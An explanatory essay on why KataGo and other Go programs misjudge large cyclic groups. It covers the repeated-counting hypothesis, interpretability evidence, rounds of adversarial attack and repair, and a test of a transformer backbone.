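The argument starts from the fact that each convolution passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu compares a stack of convolutions to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Each convolution also has its own weights, so training has to find how to pass the message on separately for every layer. KataGo's global pooling does not solve this problem, because its summary of the board does not show which liberties belong to which group.

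Under these conditions a running count is fairly easy to learn. Wu's example is a stone with an empty point to its north and stones of its own colour to its east and west. A message arrives from the east that there are three liberties in that direction, and one arrives from the west that there is one. The stone adds its own liberty to each, then sends 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east. Its own total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Each message covers only the stones on the side it came from, so no stone's liberties enter the total twice. The method works for any group whose stones form a line or branch like a tree, provided there are enough layers. (An empty point that touches the group in two places would count double, and Wu assumes that the network subtracts something for that.)

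In a ring, a message that leaves a stone towards the west eventually returns from the east, and the network then adds the stone's liberty to a total that already includes it. To prevent this, the message would have to carry a record of where its liberties came from or which part of the ring it had already covered. Programmers face the same problem when they write code that moves through a set of connected points, and they usually solve it by keeping a list of the points already visited. Wu notes that code without the list is shorter, needs less memory and works on trees, but fails on loops. A neural network would have to use some of its channels to store an equivalent of the list.

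Self-play does little to train the network to do so. Suppose a large ring appears in one game in a thousand, the upper limit of Wu's guess, and stays on the board for 50 of its 250 positions. One training position in 5,000 then contains a ring. Even if the network predicts the wrong winner with full confidence in all of them, the squared error is at most 4 per position, which adds at most 0.0008 to the average. A network that always gives both players even chances has an average squared error of 1.

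The pressure to correct the faulty count is probably weaker still, because the count often leads to the right verdict, as Wu points out in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. An enclosed point is a false eye if the stones around it belong to separate groups that can connect only by filling it. The opponent can put one of those groups in atari, and saving it uses up the eye. But if the stones also connect around the rest of a ring, the opponent can't put part of them in atari alone, and the point works as a real eye. Players call a ring that lives on two such eyes a two-headed dragon. Some of the large rings that appear in self-play are alive for this reason, so a network that judges them alive isn't penalized for its faulty count.

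Small rings escape the problem because they fit within the reach of a few convolutions, so the network can learn the whole shape directly.

### A ring of sixteen stones

An idealised example shows how the total grows. Take a ring of 16 black stones, numbered in order, with only two liberties: an empty point beside stone 1 and another beside stone 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, totals travel in one direction, one stone per convolution. At each step, every stone takes the total that the stone behind it had one step earlier and adds its own liberty if it has one. If ℓ_i is the number of liberties beside stone i, its total after t steps is

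T_i(t) = ℓ_i + T_{i−1}(t − 1)

and all totals start at zero. In the ring, the stone behind stone 1 is stone 16. For comparison, lay 16 stones out in an open chain with the same two liberties, so that there is nothing behind stone 1. The table follows the total at stone 16.

| Steps | Ring | Open chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 | 4 | 2 |
| 48 | 6 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 |

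After 16 steps the total has gone round the ring once and is correct, at 2. After 32 steps it is 4 and after 80 it is 10, while the open chain's total never exceeds 2. A ring of n stones with L liberties reaches a total of kL after kn steps. The 40-block KataGo network has 81 convolutions, enough for five laps of this ring. The dead ring of twenty stones from the last section has 24 liberties, so four laps would give it a total of 96. If totals travelled both ways round and each stone added them, the error would grow about twice as fast.

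The procedure fails because it adds, so it can count the same liberty more than once. A procedure that finds a group by marking its stones one after another avoids this problem, since marking a stone a second time changes nothing. Repetition is also harmless when checking whether a stone reaches an empty point, which is the yes-or-no question in Tromp and Taylor's rule of capture. A network could therefore be right that a ring has some liberty left and still be badly wrong about how many.

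Taken literally, the arithmetic implies that a deeper network should overcount more, because a total can travel round the ring more times. It also implies that a very large ring should be overcounted less than a medium-sized one, since 81 convolutions carry a total twice round a ring of 40 stones but less than once round a ring of 90. A real network may not follow the arithmetic so closely. It might count in only some of its layers, or treat all totals above a certain size alike. Still, testing rings of different sizes on networks of different depths would be a fairly easy way to look for signs of repeated counting.

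### Breaking the ring

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that loops fully explain the misjudgment. KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which some of a group's liberties lie inside it, next to the enemy stones it surrounds, so the essay's author suspected that something else was involved, though he had no more precise theory. Wu replied that those simpler problems contain no large ring. If KataGo gets them right and fails only when a ring is present, the failure must come from the ring rather than the inside liberties.

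Wu backed this up with edited positions, in which the error disappears once the surrounding stones no longer form a closed ring. Opening the ring could also let the inner group out, which would change the fight, so Wu used a crosscut, four stones in a square with each colour on two opposite corners. The surrounding stones then touch only diagonally at that spot, which breaks the ring without connecting the inner stones to the outside. It also made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group.

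These tests rule out size as the cause, because KataGo correctly judges a ring broken in one place, which is about as large as it was before. Networks do miscount the liberties of large groups, particularly ones that spread out like sea urchins, as Wu wrote in *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*. Language models that play Go seem to have a similar weakness. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found that a model recognised atari less accurately when the groups were larger.

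The edited positions show what triggers the error but not how it arises. Repeated counting would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms. An opponent has to cut a ring in two places to split it, and groups that are hard to split are usually strong, so a network that had learned to rate well-connected groups as strong might overrate a ring without counting anything. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the ring closed and varying its number of liberties or eyes. The error should grow with each one added if repeated counting is the cause, but depend mainly on the connections if the other explanation is right.

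Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing. This fits the simple version of Wu's account poorly, because such a ring is strictly an open chain. They suggest that the network probably treats it as a ring anyway. That is plausible, since a gap that the owner can fill at any time is almost a connection, and strong players treat it as one. If so, the count travels along stones the network predicts will connect, as well as stones that are already connected.

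Programs that different teams trained separately also make this error. The clearest evidence comes from Wu's tests of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. Wu had seen the first two struggle with such groups a couple of years before the adversary appeared, but only the adversary showed that an opponent could create these positions almost at will. A video that Tony Wang cited in the discussion of the essay shows two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and Fine Art, also misjudging rings. That so many programs make the same mistake is probably not a coincidence. But as far as anyone outside the two Chinese companies can tell, the programs share both a design and a training method, so the shared error does not show which of the two causes it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also found the weakness in a program without a convolutional backbone, which suggests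 that it does not depend on passing numbers between neighbours.

### Two channels at layer 26

To find where in KataGo's network its judgement goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that only one contained a closed ring. They built one pair by hand, with few moves available. Another came from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, and a third was based on one of the adversary's games. The pair from the human game differed only in the colour of one stone.

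The change did not affect any liberty count, the life or death of any group, or the best next moves, and it moved the score by at most one point. KataGo's liberty inputs therefore do not help the network tell the two boards apart. Yet in the hand-built pair and the pair from the human game, where the ring is dead, many versions of the network evaluated the two boards very differently.

The difference was clearest at layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels changed across the entire board. The researchers call the main two M4 and K15. They counted each residual block as one layer, so layer 26 is about 50 convolutions into the network. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. In the third pair, the ring is alive whether or not it is closed, and M4 and K15 changed more faintly. As a control, the researchers took a version of that position with the ring already broken and changed a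 stone that did not affect the ring. M4 and K15 no longer stood out, so they do not simply react to any small change on the board.

The researchers also compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training. The last two had trained on positions with rings. On the ring from the human game, the newest version differed little from the older ones up to about layer 11. The difference became pronounced around layer 16 and was larger at layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, training on rings had changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

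Wang and colleagues caution that M4 and K15 may be only the channels the problem affects most, not its root, because the networks start to differ before layer 26. A running count should also appear on the stones of the ring and grow from layer to layer, but these channels changed everywhere on the board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. A channel that carried a general estimate of who is winning would behave this way. It would also change when the network's judgment of the ring changed, change less when the ring was alive in both positions, and change again in a network that had learned to judge the ring correctly. If M4 and K15 carry such an estimate, they reflect the mistaken judgment but show little about how the network reached it. This reading is an inference, but nothing in the comparison rules it out.

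A comparison of activations is also weaker evidence than the patching that Du used to study ladders, because it doesn't show that the channels affect the evaluation. The equivalent test here would be to run the network on the closed ring, copy in the activations of M4 and K15 from the broken ring, and see whether the evaluation becomes correct. Doing the same with channels in earlier layers might show where the error begins. To test Wu's account, a researcher would have to find a quantity that increases with each pass around the ring.

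### Eyes or liberties

In the example above, KataGo's liberty inputs would give all sixteen stones the correct count of 2 from the start. If the network's only mistake were miscounting liberties, these inputs should correct it once a ring was down to three liberties. But KataGo often stays confident until a move before the capture, so a miscount can't fully explain why it judges the ring safe.

An inflated count could still explain why KataGo plays elsewhere before the inputs mark a ring, and by then saving the ring may be impossible. It would not explain why KataGo remains confident afterwards.

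Wu thinks the explanation is more likely to involve eyes than liberties. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu reports that the networks seem to misjudge eyes in exactly the same way as liberties, and explains why overcounting eyes would do more damage. Groups with two or more eyes almost always live in the training data, so a network that counts that many in a ring should predict with certainty that it lives. The value of extra liberties, however, depends on the surrounding groups. If all the enemy groups around a ring have two eyes, a ring without eyes will die however many liberties it has, so a network could count 96 liberties and still correctly classify the ring as dead.

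If the example ring has only one real eye, it is dead once living enemy stones enclose it. But if the network passed a running total of eyes around the ring, that total would reach one after 16 steps and two after 32, which would be enough to judge the group alive. Wu describes a partial eye count going round the ring, so the total could also start from less than a whole eye. If the network estimated a 40 percent chance of an eye somewhere, five laps would bring the total to two.

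If this is right, a ring with no prospect of an eye anywhere should be easier for the network to judge, because counting zero eyes repeatedly still gives zero. This prediction follows from the argument, but Wu does not make it. The eye version would also fit Wu's experience in 2019, when liberty inputs seemed to fix blind spots about liberty shortages but not mistakes about whether groups were alive.

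In a later interview with Go Magic, Wu described another rule about eyes that fails on rings. Players often judge an enclosed point by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is false, and otherwise it is real. The rule works for most groups in the middle of the board but not for a two-headed dragon, whose eyes look false but keep it alive. Wu suggests that networks rely on similar rules and misapply them to rare shapes. But this rule would make a living ring look dead, while the adversary wins because KataGo misjudges dead rings as alive. Loops therefore break more than one rule of thumb, but the diagonal rule doesn't replace repeated counting as an explanation of KataGo's losses.

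### How likely the explanation is

In early 2023 Wu was more than 70 percent confident that repeated counting is roughly what happens, allowing for mistakes in the details. Wu's main claim is that convolutions make the wrong procedure easy to learn and that rings are too rare for training to replace it. To support the claim about rarity, Wu pointed out that the networks' judgements of rings shifted dramatically within two months once KataGo's training included a small share of such positions. This suggests that rarity was a large part of the problem. It is weaker evidence about what the network had been doing before, since extra examples should help to correct almost any faulty procedure.

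There has been little work on the mechanism. Du, replying in the same discussion, wrote that a group in a Redwood Research training programme had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but did not get very far. Du still thought it probably would not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. In the later interview, Wu said that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default.

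Some parts of this explanation are better supported than others. The edited positions are good evidence that closed rings trigger the error, and the effect of extra training supports the claim about rarity. Repeated counting is a natural guess that accounts for both, but the only study discussed here that examines KataGo's activations on rings neither confirms it nor counts strongly against it.

### Do learning systems find the same concepts?

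The failure has also become a test case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems, including people and neural networks, converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. On this view, a child and an image classifier would both learn something like "tree" rather than a slightly different category that matches it most of the time.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis. Its author had been certain that any strong program would have learned liberties and living groups properly, because Go has simple rules and few basic concepts. KataGo had instead learned something similar that failed under attack. One commenter thought this seriously weakened the hypothesis. If every learner is drawn towards natural concepts, none should settle on a slightly different one. Yet KataGo seemed to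 have settled on a concept that agreed with liberties in nearly every ordinary game but differed just enough for a much weaker player to exploit.

Wu's answer was that there are two simple concepts here. The first is the number of distinct empty points next to the group. The second is the sum of each stone's neighbouring empty points, added up while moving along the group without turning back and corrected for points that touch the group more than once. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute. They agree on almost every group in ordinary games, so a slight difference in how easily a network learns them can determine which one it learns. On this view, whether a concept is natural depends partly on the system computing it.

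Another commenter thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and that making networks more robust would probably bring them closer to it. A third saw the adversary's success as support for the hypothesis, because the adversary had itself discovered a general idea about KataGo's errors. The essay's author suggested that the idea might count as general because people can describe the attack in terms of living groups and races to capture, and can learn to carry it out. The adversary could instead have won through a string of reasonable-looking moves in which no one could find a strategy.

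The other networks complicate the argument because they misjudge rings in the same way as KataGo. These learners did converge, but not on the concept that people use. However, they are so alike in design and training that this is weak evidence about learning systems in general. Literal liberties may also be a poor choice of natural concept for Go, since strong players care more about how many moves a capture would actually take.

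People don't start out with the correct concept either. Wu told Go Magic that the two-headed dragon confuses human players at first, and that beginners sometimes ask why such a group isn't dead. But they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, while a network needs many examples. If people and networks begin with similar rules of thumb, they differ less in the concepts they first form than in how easily they can correct them.

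## Training KataGo on cyclic positions

David Wu dealt with ladders and liberty counts by giving KataGo the right answers as input. No fast program can work out whether an arbitrary ring lives, so for rings Wu changed the training games instead. He had already fixed KataGo's mistakes in a few extremely complicated corner openings this way, by adding a large collection of those variations to the training.

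Such a repair can have three aims. The easiest is to beat the adversary that exposed the flaw. A harder one is to keep winning after someone retrains that adversary against the repaired program. The hardest is to judge rings of any shape correctly, as ordinary players do.

Tseng and colleagues give exact tests for the two harder aims. They measure resistance to retraining by how much computing an attacker needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games. Winning half never takes more computing than the victim's own training, since an exact copy of the victim would win half. The computing used to train any existing adversary is an upper limit on the amount needed, because another adversary may need less. They test correct judgement by comparing the program with a reasonably skilled player. An observer who knows how the game will go points out a few moves to the player without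 explaining why. The program fails if the player would then consistently and deliberately get a much better result.

### One game in 1,250

Since mid-December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions in which a ring is already under attack. At first, these made up about 0.08 percent of games. Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding versions in which the same group has a different number of liberties or of eyes that look false but are real.

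The contrasts matter because a network trained only on dying rings could learn that every ring dies and then misjudge the two-headed dragons that live. If a ring survives with five liberties and dies with four, the network has to take the number of liberties into account.

Based on Wu's estimate of how rare large rings are, the new games may only have doubled the number of training games that contain one. But in these games the ring is present and under attack from the first move. Wu was unsure that so few games would help, and wrote at the time, "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect". The share of these games later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

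The original adversary soon stopped winning. It had won all 50 games against the last network from before this training, which searched 200 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then tested it against a 60-block network from May 2023. The adversary won none of 400 games when KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move, and only 118 of 2,000 (5.9 percent) when KataGo played without search. The result without search shows that the network's own judgement had improved, since there was no search to correct it. Networks of three designs improved about equally from the same amount of training data.

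### Retraining against the repaired network

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary, this time against the repaired networks. After the equivalent of another 1,155 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, it won 188 of 400 games, or 47 percent, against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5 percent, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent.

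The retrained adversary still won by capturing rings. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, notes that the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The adversary had also become more specialised. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97 to 56 percent, and it won only about 13 percent of games against an 18-block KataGo network that had trained on the same games as the 60-block one.

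The repair had therefore made KataGo harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues roughly guessed from the trend in the win rate that the adversary would need about 10,000 processor-days to win 90 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had needed less than a quarter of that to do better against the unrepaired network. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacking KataGo take too much computation to be practical. KataGo has continued to train on ring positions, so its later networks can be used to test this idea.

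### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They trained one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on rings, hoping it would find a new attack. The new adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits without using a ring. They estimate that this network becomes superhuman at roughly 64 visits. Training the adversary, including the early version, took 1,865 processor-days, about 6 percent of what KataGo's training took.

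In the gift attack, KataGo fills an empty point next to its own lone stone, which makes a pair of stones with one liberty. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo could normally take that stone back, but doing so would restore the board to its position before the gift, and the rule against repeated positions forbids that. The adversary uses the time to make a second eye and bring a dead group back to life. KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, because the board would then be different. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

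The mistake is odd because one of KataGo's inputs marks points where the repetition rule forbids a move. Giving up the two stones would not help KataGo even without the rule.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the adversary could not yet benefit from them, and repeated the offer in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary made one eye at the top, so another offer there would save its whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it did the same on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

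More search largely prevents the mistake, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack successfully when KataGo played without search but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He suspects that KataGo has to search the area enough to favor accepting the gift but not enough to find what follows, a balance that is hard for a person to arrange. A ring attack doesn't require this balance because it works better the less KataGo searches near the ring.

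The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits of search. Wu examined older networks and found that they also misjudge the positions the adversary sets up, so the flaw is not new to the later networks. The adversary had probably specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions.

### A narrower ring, then a larger one

The cyclic attack still worked against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that Wang's team had retrained and trained it for another 1,098 processor-days, switching its opponent to newer KataGo networks as they came out over several months. The adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's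 training had blocked many versions of the attack and left only a narrow range that worked reliably.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. The gift adversary, which had been winning 91 percent of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200. The ring adversary's win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair.

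Tseng and colleagues then retrained the 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network, which took only 293 processor-days. The retrained adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising because games against deeper search had begun to take a lot of compute.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins against deeper search | Added training (processor-days) | Total training as a share of KataGo's |
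|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223 (from scratch) | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |

(The share for 2022 is 10 percent here and 14 percent in Wang and colleagues' account because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

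The last column includes the training that each adversary inherited from earlier ones. An attacker who started from scratch and followed the same route would have needed between 1.5 and 2 times as much compute as the original adversary. KataGo's training compute nearly doubled over the same period, so the compute needed for an attack, relative to KataGo's training, hardly changed. An attacker who can start from an existing adversary needs only the added training, which fell by about three quarters between the first retraining and the last.

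This fall does not mean that KataGo was getting worse. Tseng and colleagues had improved their training settings, mainly by making KataGo play during the adversary's training as it would in the final test. The shape an adversary finds also matters. The large-ring adversary won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained for that network won 27 percent with almost four times the added compute. The December network had therefore been open to a stronger attack that took less compute and that nobody had found yet. Still, the guess that a 90 percent win rate would take 10,000 days now looks far too high, since 293 days were enough for 75 percent against a network with nearly five times as much training on ring positions.

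With deep search, KataGo had become harder for adversaries to beat since 2022. The original adversary won 82 percent of games against the 2022 network at a million visits, while the large-ring adversary won 56 percent against the May 2024 network at about a fifteenth as many. But extra search still corrects this mistake more slowly than ordinary ones. Tseng and colleagues had each network play a copy of itself whose search was fixed, and measured how quickly extra visits raised the network's win rate. Each network needed more search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome its own copy, although the adversaries play like beginners.

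Pelrine, who had beaten an earlier KataGo almost every time, needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits to copy the narrow ring attack successfully against the December 2023 network. He succeeded only after arranging for the last move threatening the ring to also make a valuable capture elsewhere, so that it looked like an ordinary move. The large ring attack was much easier, and he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He built a big group for KataGo to surround and gave his own surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to see the danger early.

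### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers could add new positions only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both finding attacks and training against them. Starting with the 2022 network and the original adversary, they retrained the network until it beat the adversary, then retrained the adversary until it did better against the new network. They repeated these two steps for nine rounds.

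During training, the victim played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, a far larger share than KataGo's few tenths of a percent. The rest were self-play games to preserve its general strength. The victim searched 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. About half of the adversary's visits used the victim's large network to predict the victim's replies, so the two sides needed roughly the same amount of compute per game.

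| Round | Victim's training (processor-days) | Adversary's training (processor-days) | What the adversary built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | a small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | a very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | a smaller ring, nearer the centre along one axis |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | a small inner group at the edge of the adversary's own area |
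| 5 | 12 | 862 | much the same, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | much the same |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | an inner group usually containing two or three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | an inner group usually containing one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | a diamond of four stones inside the ring |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, and won more than 95 percent of games with 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. But the victims rarely reached 100 percent, even against such a weak player, and they remained easy to beat when they used only a few visits.

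Finding an attack took 18 times as much compute as repairing it. By the fifth round the adversaries were making slow progress, and Tseng and colleagues cut some of the later runs short. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against victims with 16 or more visits, so the victims that trained against them may not have learned much. The adversary from round 9 beat the victims from every round, even when the victims used deep search. This suggests that the earlier adversaries did badly because they had got stuck on poor versions of the attack, not because the defence had started to work.

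The final victim never trained against the round 9 adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that this adversary won 90 percent of games against the victim and took 26 percent as much computing to train. The win rate presumably applies to light search, since the adversary won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The adversary's computing total includes all the earlier adversaries, and the victim's includes the adversaries it trained against.

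An outside attacker would not have the intermediate networks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the final victim alone, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. The new adversary went back to using cyclic groups. Its training took 5 percent as much computing as the victim's, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

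*Iterated adversarial training*, also on the project's website, goes through one of its games. The adversary gets the victim to build its ring partly from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. The opponent can't separate the pairs, because the owner answers a move on one point by playing on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and then threatens to split the joints one by one. Each time the victim connects, it fills one of its own liberties. At move 222 the victim should have captured stones instead, and on the next move it lost the whole ring.

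Another new adversary, which passes for its first few turns, won 91 percent of games against victims with 512 visits and 5 percent against victims with 4,096. These adversaries use 600 visits themselves, which helps them but can't be the main reason they win. When Tseng and colleagues cut both new ring adversaries and the gift adversary to 64 visits, the adversaries still won between 55 and 91 percent of games against victims with 512. With no search at all, they won between 13 and 29 percent.

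The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the most encouraging result for the defence. Both new adversaries had stopped improving by the end of their training, but more training might still help. The original adversary had also seemed stuck against search before it suddenly began to win. The round 9 adversary can beat the final victim at 65,536 visits, even though it never trained against more than 512.

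The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the final victim, though the final victim was still far stronger than any human player in ordinary games.

### One shape at a time, or slow general progress

These results have two possible explanations. The network may learn each kind of ring separately, so that training on one kind does not improve its play on the others. Or it may be getting better at rings in general, but too slowly to keep up with an adversary that can concentrate on its weakest point.

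The sudden changes in win rate suggest that the network learns each variation separately. Adding positions from the narrow ring attack cut that adversary's wins from 65 to 3 percent, but an attack with a larger ring then won 75 percent of games. In the nine rounds, small changes to the inner group made the attack work again. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learn does not carry over smoothly between variations. To a person, the variations are the same problem, and anyone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties.

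A shortage of examples alone is unlikely to explain KataGo's weakness in cyclic positions. Between December 2022 and May 2024, KataGo's training added about 1.26 billion positions. If between 0.08 and 0.3 percent of them came from the ring games, the network saw roughly one to four million such positions.

There is also evidence that the victims learned something general. None of the victims in the nine rounds trained against the narrow ring adversary, which was trained against KataGo's official networks. They still got steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds, and it won only 5 percent of games against the final victim. This suggests that they learned more than the exact shapes in their training games. But the improvement stopped after the fourth round, and KataGo's December 2023 network did less well against an unfamiliar adversary. The round 9 adversary, which had never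 played that network in training, won 36 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

The amount of training the attacks needed fits slow general progress less well. If KataGo were steadily closing off the whole family of ring attacks, each new adversary should need more added training than the one before it, but the last one needed the least. Even a rise would have been weak evidence of progress, because an attack that needed less training might have been missed. Finding an attack that needs little training shows directly that the network is still easy to exploit.

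The two readings can be combined. The network may generalise only to rings fairly similar to those it has seen, in which case each repair covers a group of similar shapes and the adversary searches for rings outside those groups. If Wu's explanation of the error is right, a network that had learned not to count the same eyes or liberties twice should have handled large and small rings alike. The remaining gaps suggest that training has instead taught the network exceptions to a faulty count. Wang and colleagues' comparison of networks fits this, since they found that training on rings had mostly changed the later layers, although they looked only at the first months of that training. A more direct test would be to exclude one kind of ring from training, such as very large ones, and check whether the network judges it more accurately as it trains on the others.

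The 56 percent win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the May 2024 network did not yet evaluate rings accurately enough for search to correct its errors. A network that is roughly right about rings might not need a perfect count, because search could work out the details.

KataGo has clearly achieved only the first of the three aims, beating a fixed adversary. This took between 8 and 85 processor-days in each of the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks. They suggest finding ways to train adversaries with less computation, or training a population of different players against one another so that attacks like this turn up during ordinary training. Another option is to let the program keep learning while it is under attack, so that the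 adversary no longer has the advantage of playing an opponent that doesn't change.

### KataGo since May 2024

The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released the first network of a larger 28-block series the same month, but the team did not test it because they would have had to adapt their software. The 2024 win rates therefore do not cover the strongest networks available even then.

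KataGo's update log lists several stronger networks since then. In March 2026 an outside contributor released one trained with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data, and in April the project began to use an even larger 40-block network for self-play. By September 2026 KataGo had moved on to training transformer models. No tests against adversaries appear in the log up to April 2026. The project's ratings don't show how well the networks resist adversaries, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may also inflate them slightly, according to the site.

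Networks trained on the project's shared games also learn from the ring positions in them, so the newer ones probably resist the attacks that Wu has already added. This is only weak evidence that they would resist an adversary trained specifically against them. The May 2024 network also resisted the earlier attacks, but it took 293 processor-days to find a new one that worked.

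## Replacing the convolutional network

Wu added inputs and ring positions without changing the core of KataGo's network. A more drastic repair is to replace the convolutions. The other programs known to misjudge rings also seem to use convolutional networks, so the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says a shared property like this is a more likely cause than a separate flaw in each program.

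Yan-Ru Ju and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan extend the suspicion to ladders in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. A convolution combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone takes many steps to arrive. Long ladders and large rings both depend on distant stones.

Nine residual blocks are enough for a signal to cross the whole board, so the hypothesis makes more sense as a claim that the network may not learn to relay a signal through many layers if doing so rarely helps in the training games.

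The strong version of the hypothesis is that convolutions are necessary for the errors. If so, a network without them should judge rings and ladders correctly. A weaker version is that convolutions make the right judgement harder to learn, so a network with a different design should make fewer errors after similar training.

### Every point at once

The usual alternative is attention, the core operation of transformers. It works on a set of tokens, which in Go can be the points of the board. Each point i computes three lists of numbers from its current data: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer compares the query of point i with the key of every point j and turns the results into weights,

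a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of a query or key. Point i then receives the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. In a standard transformer, such as the one in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The survey *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) credits this direct access from each token to all the others with making distant dependencies easier to capture.

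KataGo's global pooling also carries information across the board in one step, but it sends the same summary to every point. With attention, the point where a ladder starts can give nearly all its weight to one stone in the far corner, while the point next to it attends to a different part of the board.

The network still has to learn which parts of the board are relevant and how to use the information from them. For a ladder, it has to find the right diagonal and detect whether the breaker is about to be captured. For a group, it has to identify which stones are connected. Two black stones look the same whether or not they are connected, because the connection depends on the stones between them.

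Counting liberties is also awkward for attention, because the weights add up to 1 and the result is an average. A stone that attends equally to all 16 stones of a ring with two liberties receives 2/16, and a stone that does the same in a group of 32 with four liberties receives 4/32, which is the same value. The network also needs the size of the group to recover the count.

Attention could repeat the mistake that Wu suspects in convolutional networks, where a running total goes round a ring and the same liberties are added again. Suppose the network stores at each stone a total for the stretch of chain ending there. In every layer, it adds the total stored at the stone just beyond that stretch, so the stretch doubles from 1 stone to 2, 4, 8 and 16. In a ring of 16 stones with two liberties, the total is correct after four layers, but it rises to 4 after five and 8 after six. In an open chain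 of the same length, it stays at 2. Nobody has found a network that counts this way, and the example only shows that quick access to distant stones does not prevent double counting.

### A Go program with a transformer backbone

To test whether convolutions cause the ring error, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's residual blocks with a vision transformer, which is designed for images. It pads the board to 20 by 20 with an extra row and column, then divides it into 100 tokens of two by two points each. The final network has 16 layers and about 29 million weights. It keeps KataGo's output layers and its inputs, including the ladder grids, so the experiment tests the hypothesis about rings but provides little evidence about ladders.

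The program learned only from games between its own transformer networks, so it could not have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional program. Tseng and colleagues began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 layers and finally 16, training each larger network on its predecessors' games before it played its own. The whole process took 563 processor-days, compared with the 21,681 they estimate for KataGo's 2022 network.

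The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network. The team trained a 10-block convolutional network with nearly the same settings for 121 processor-days, and it ended up about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many weights.

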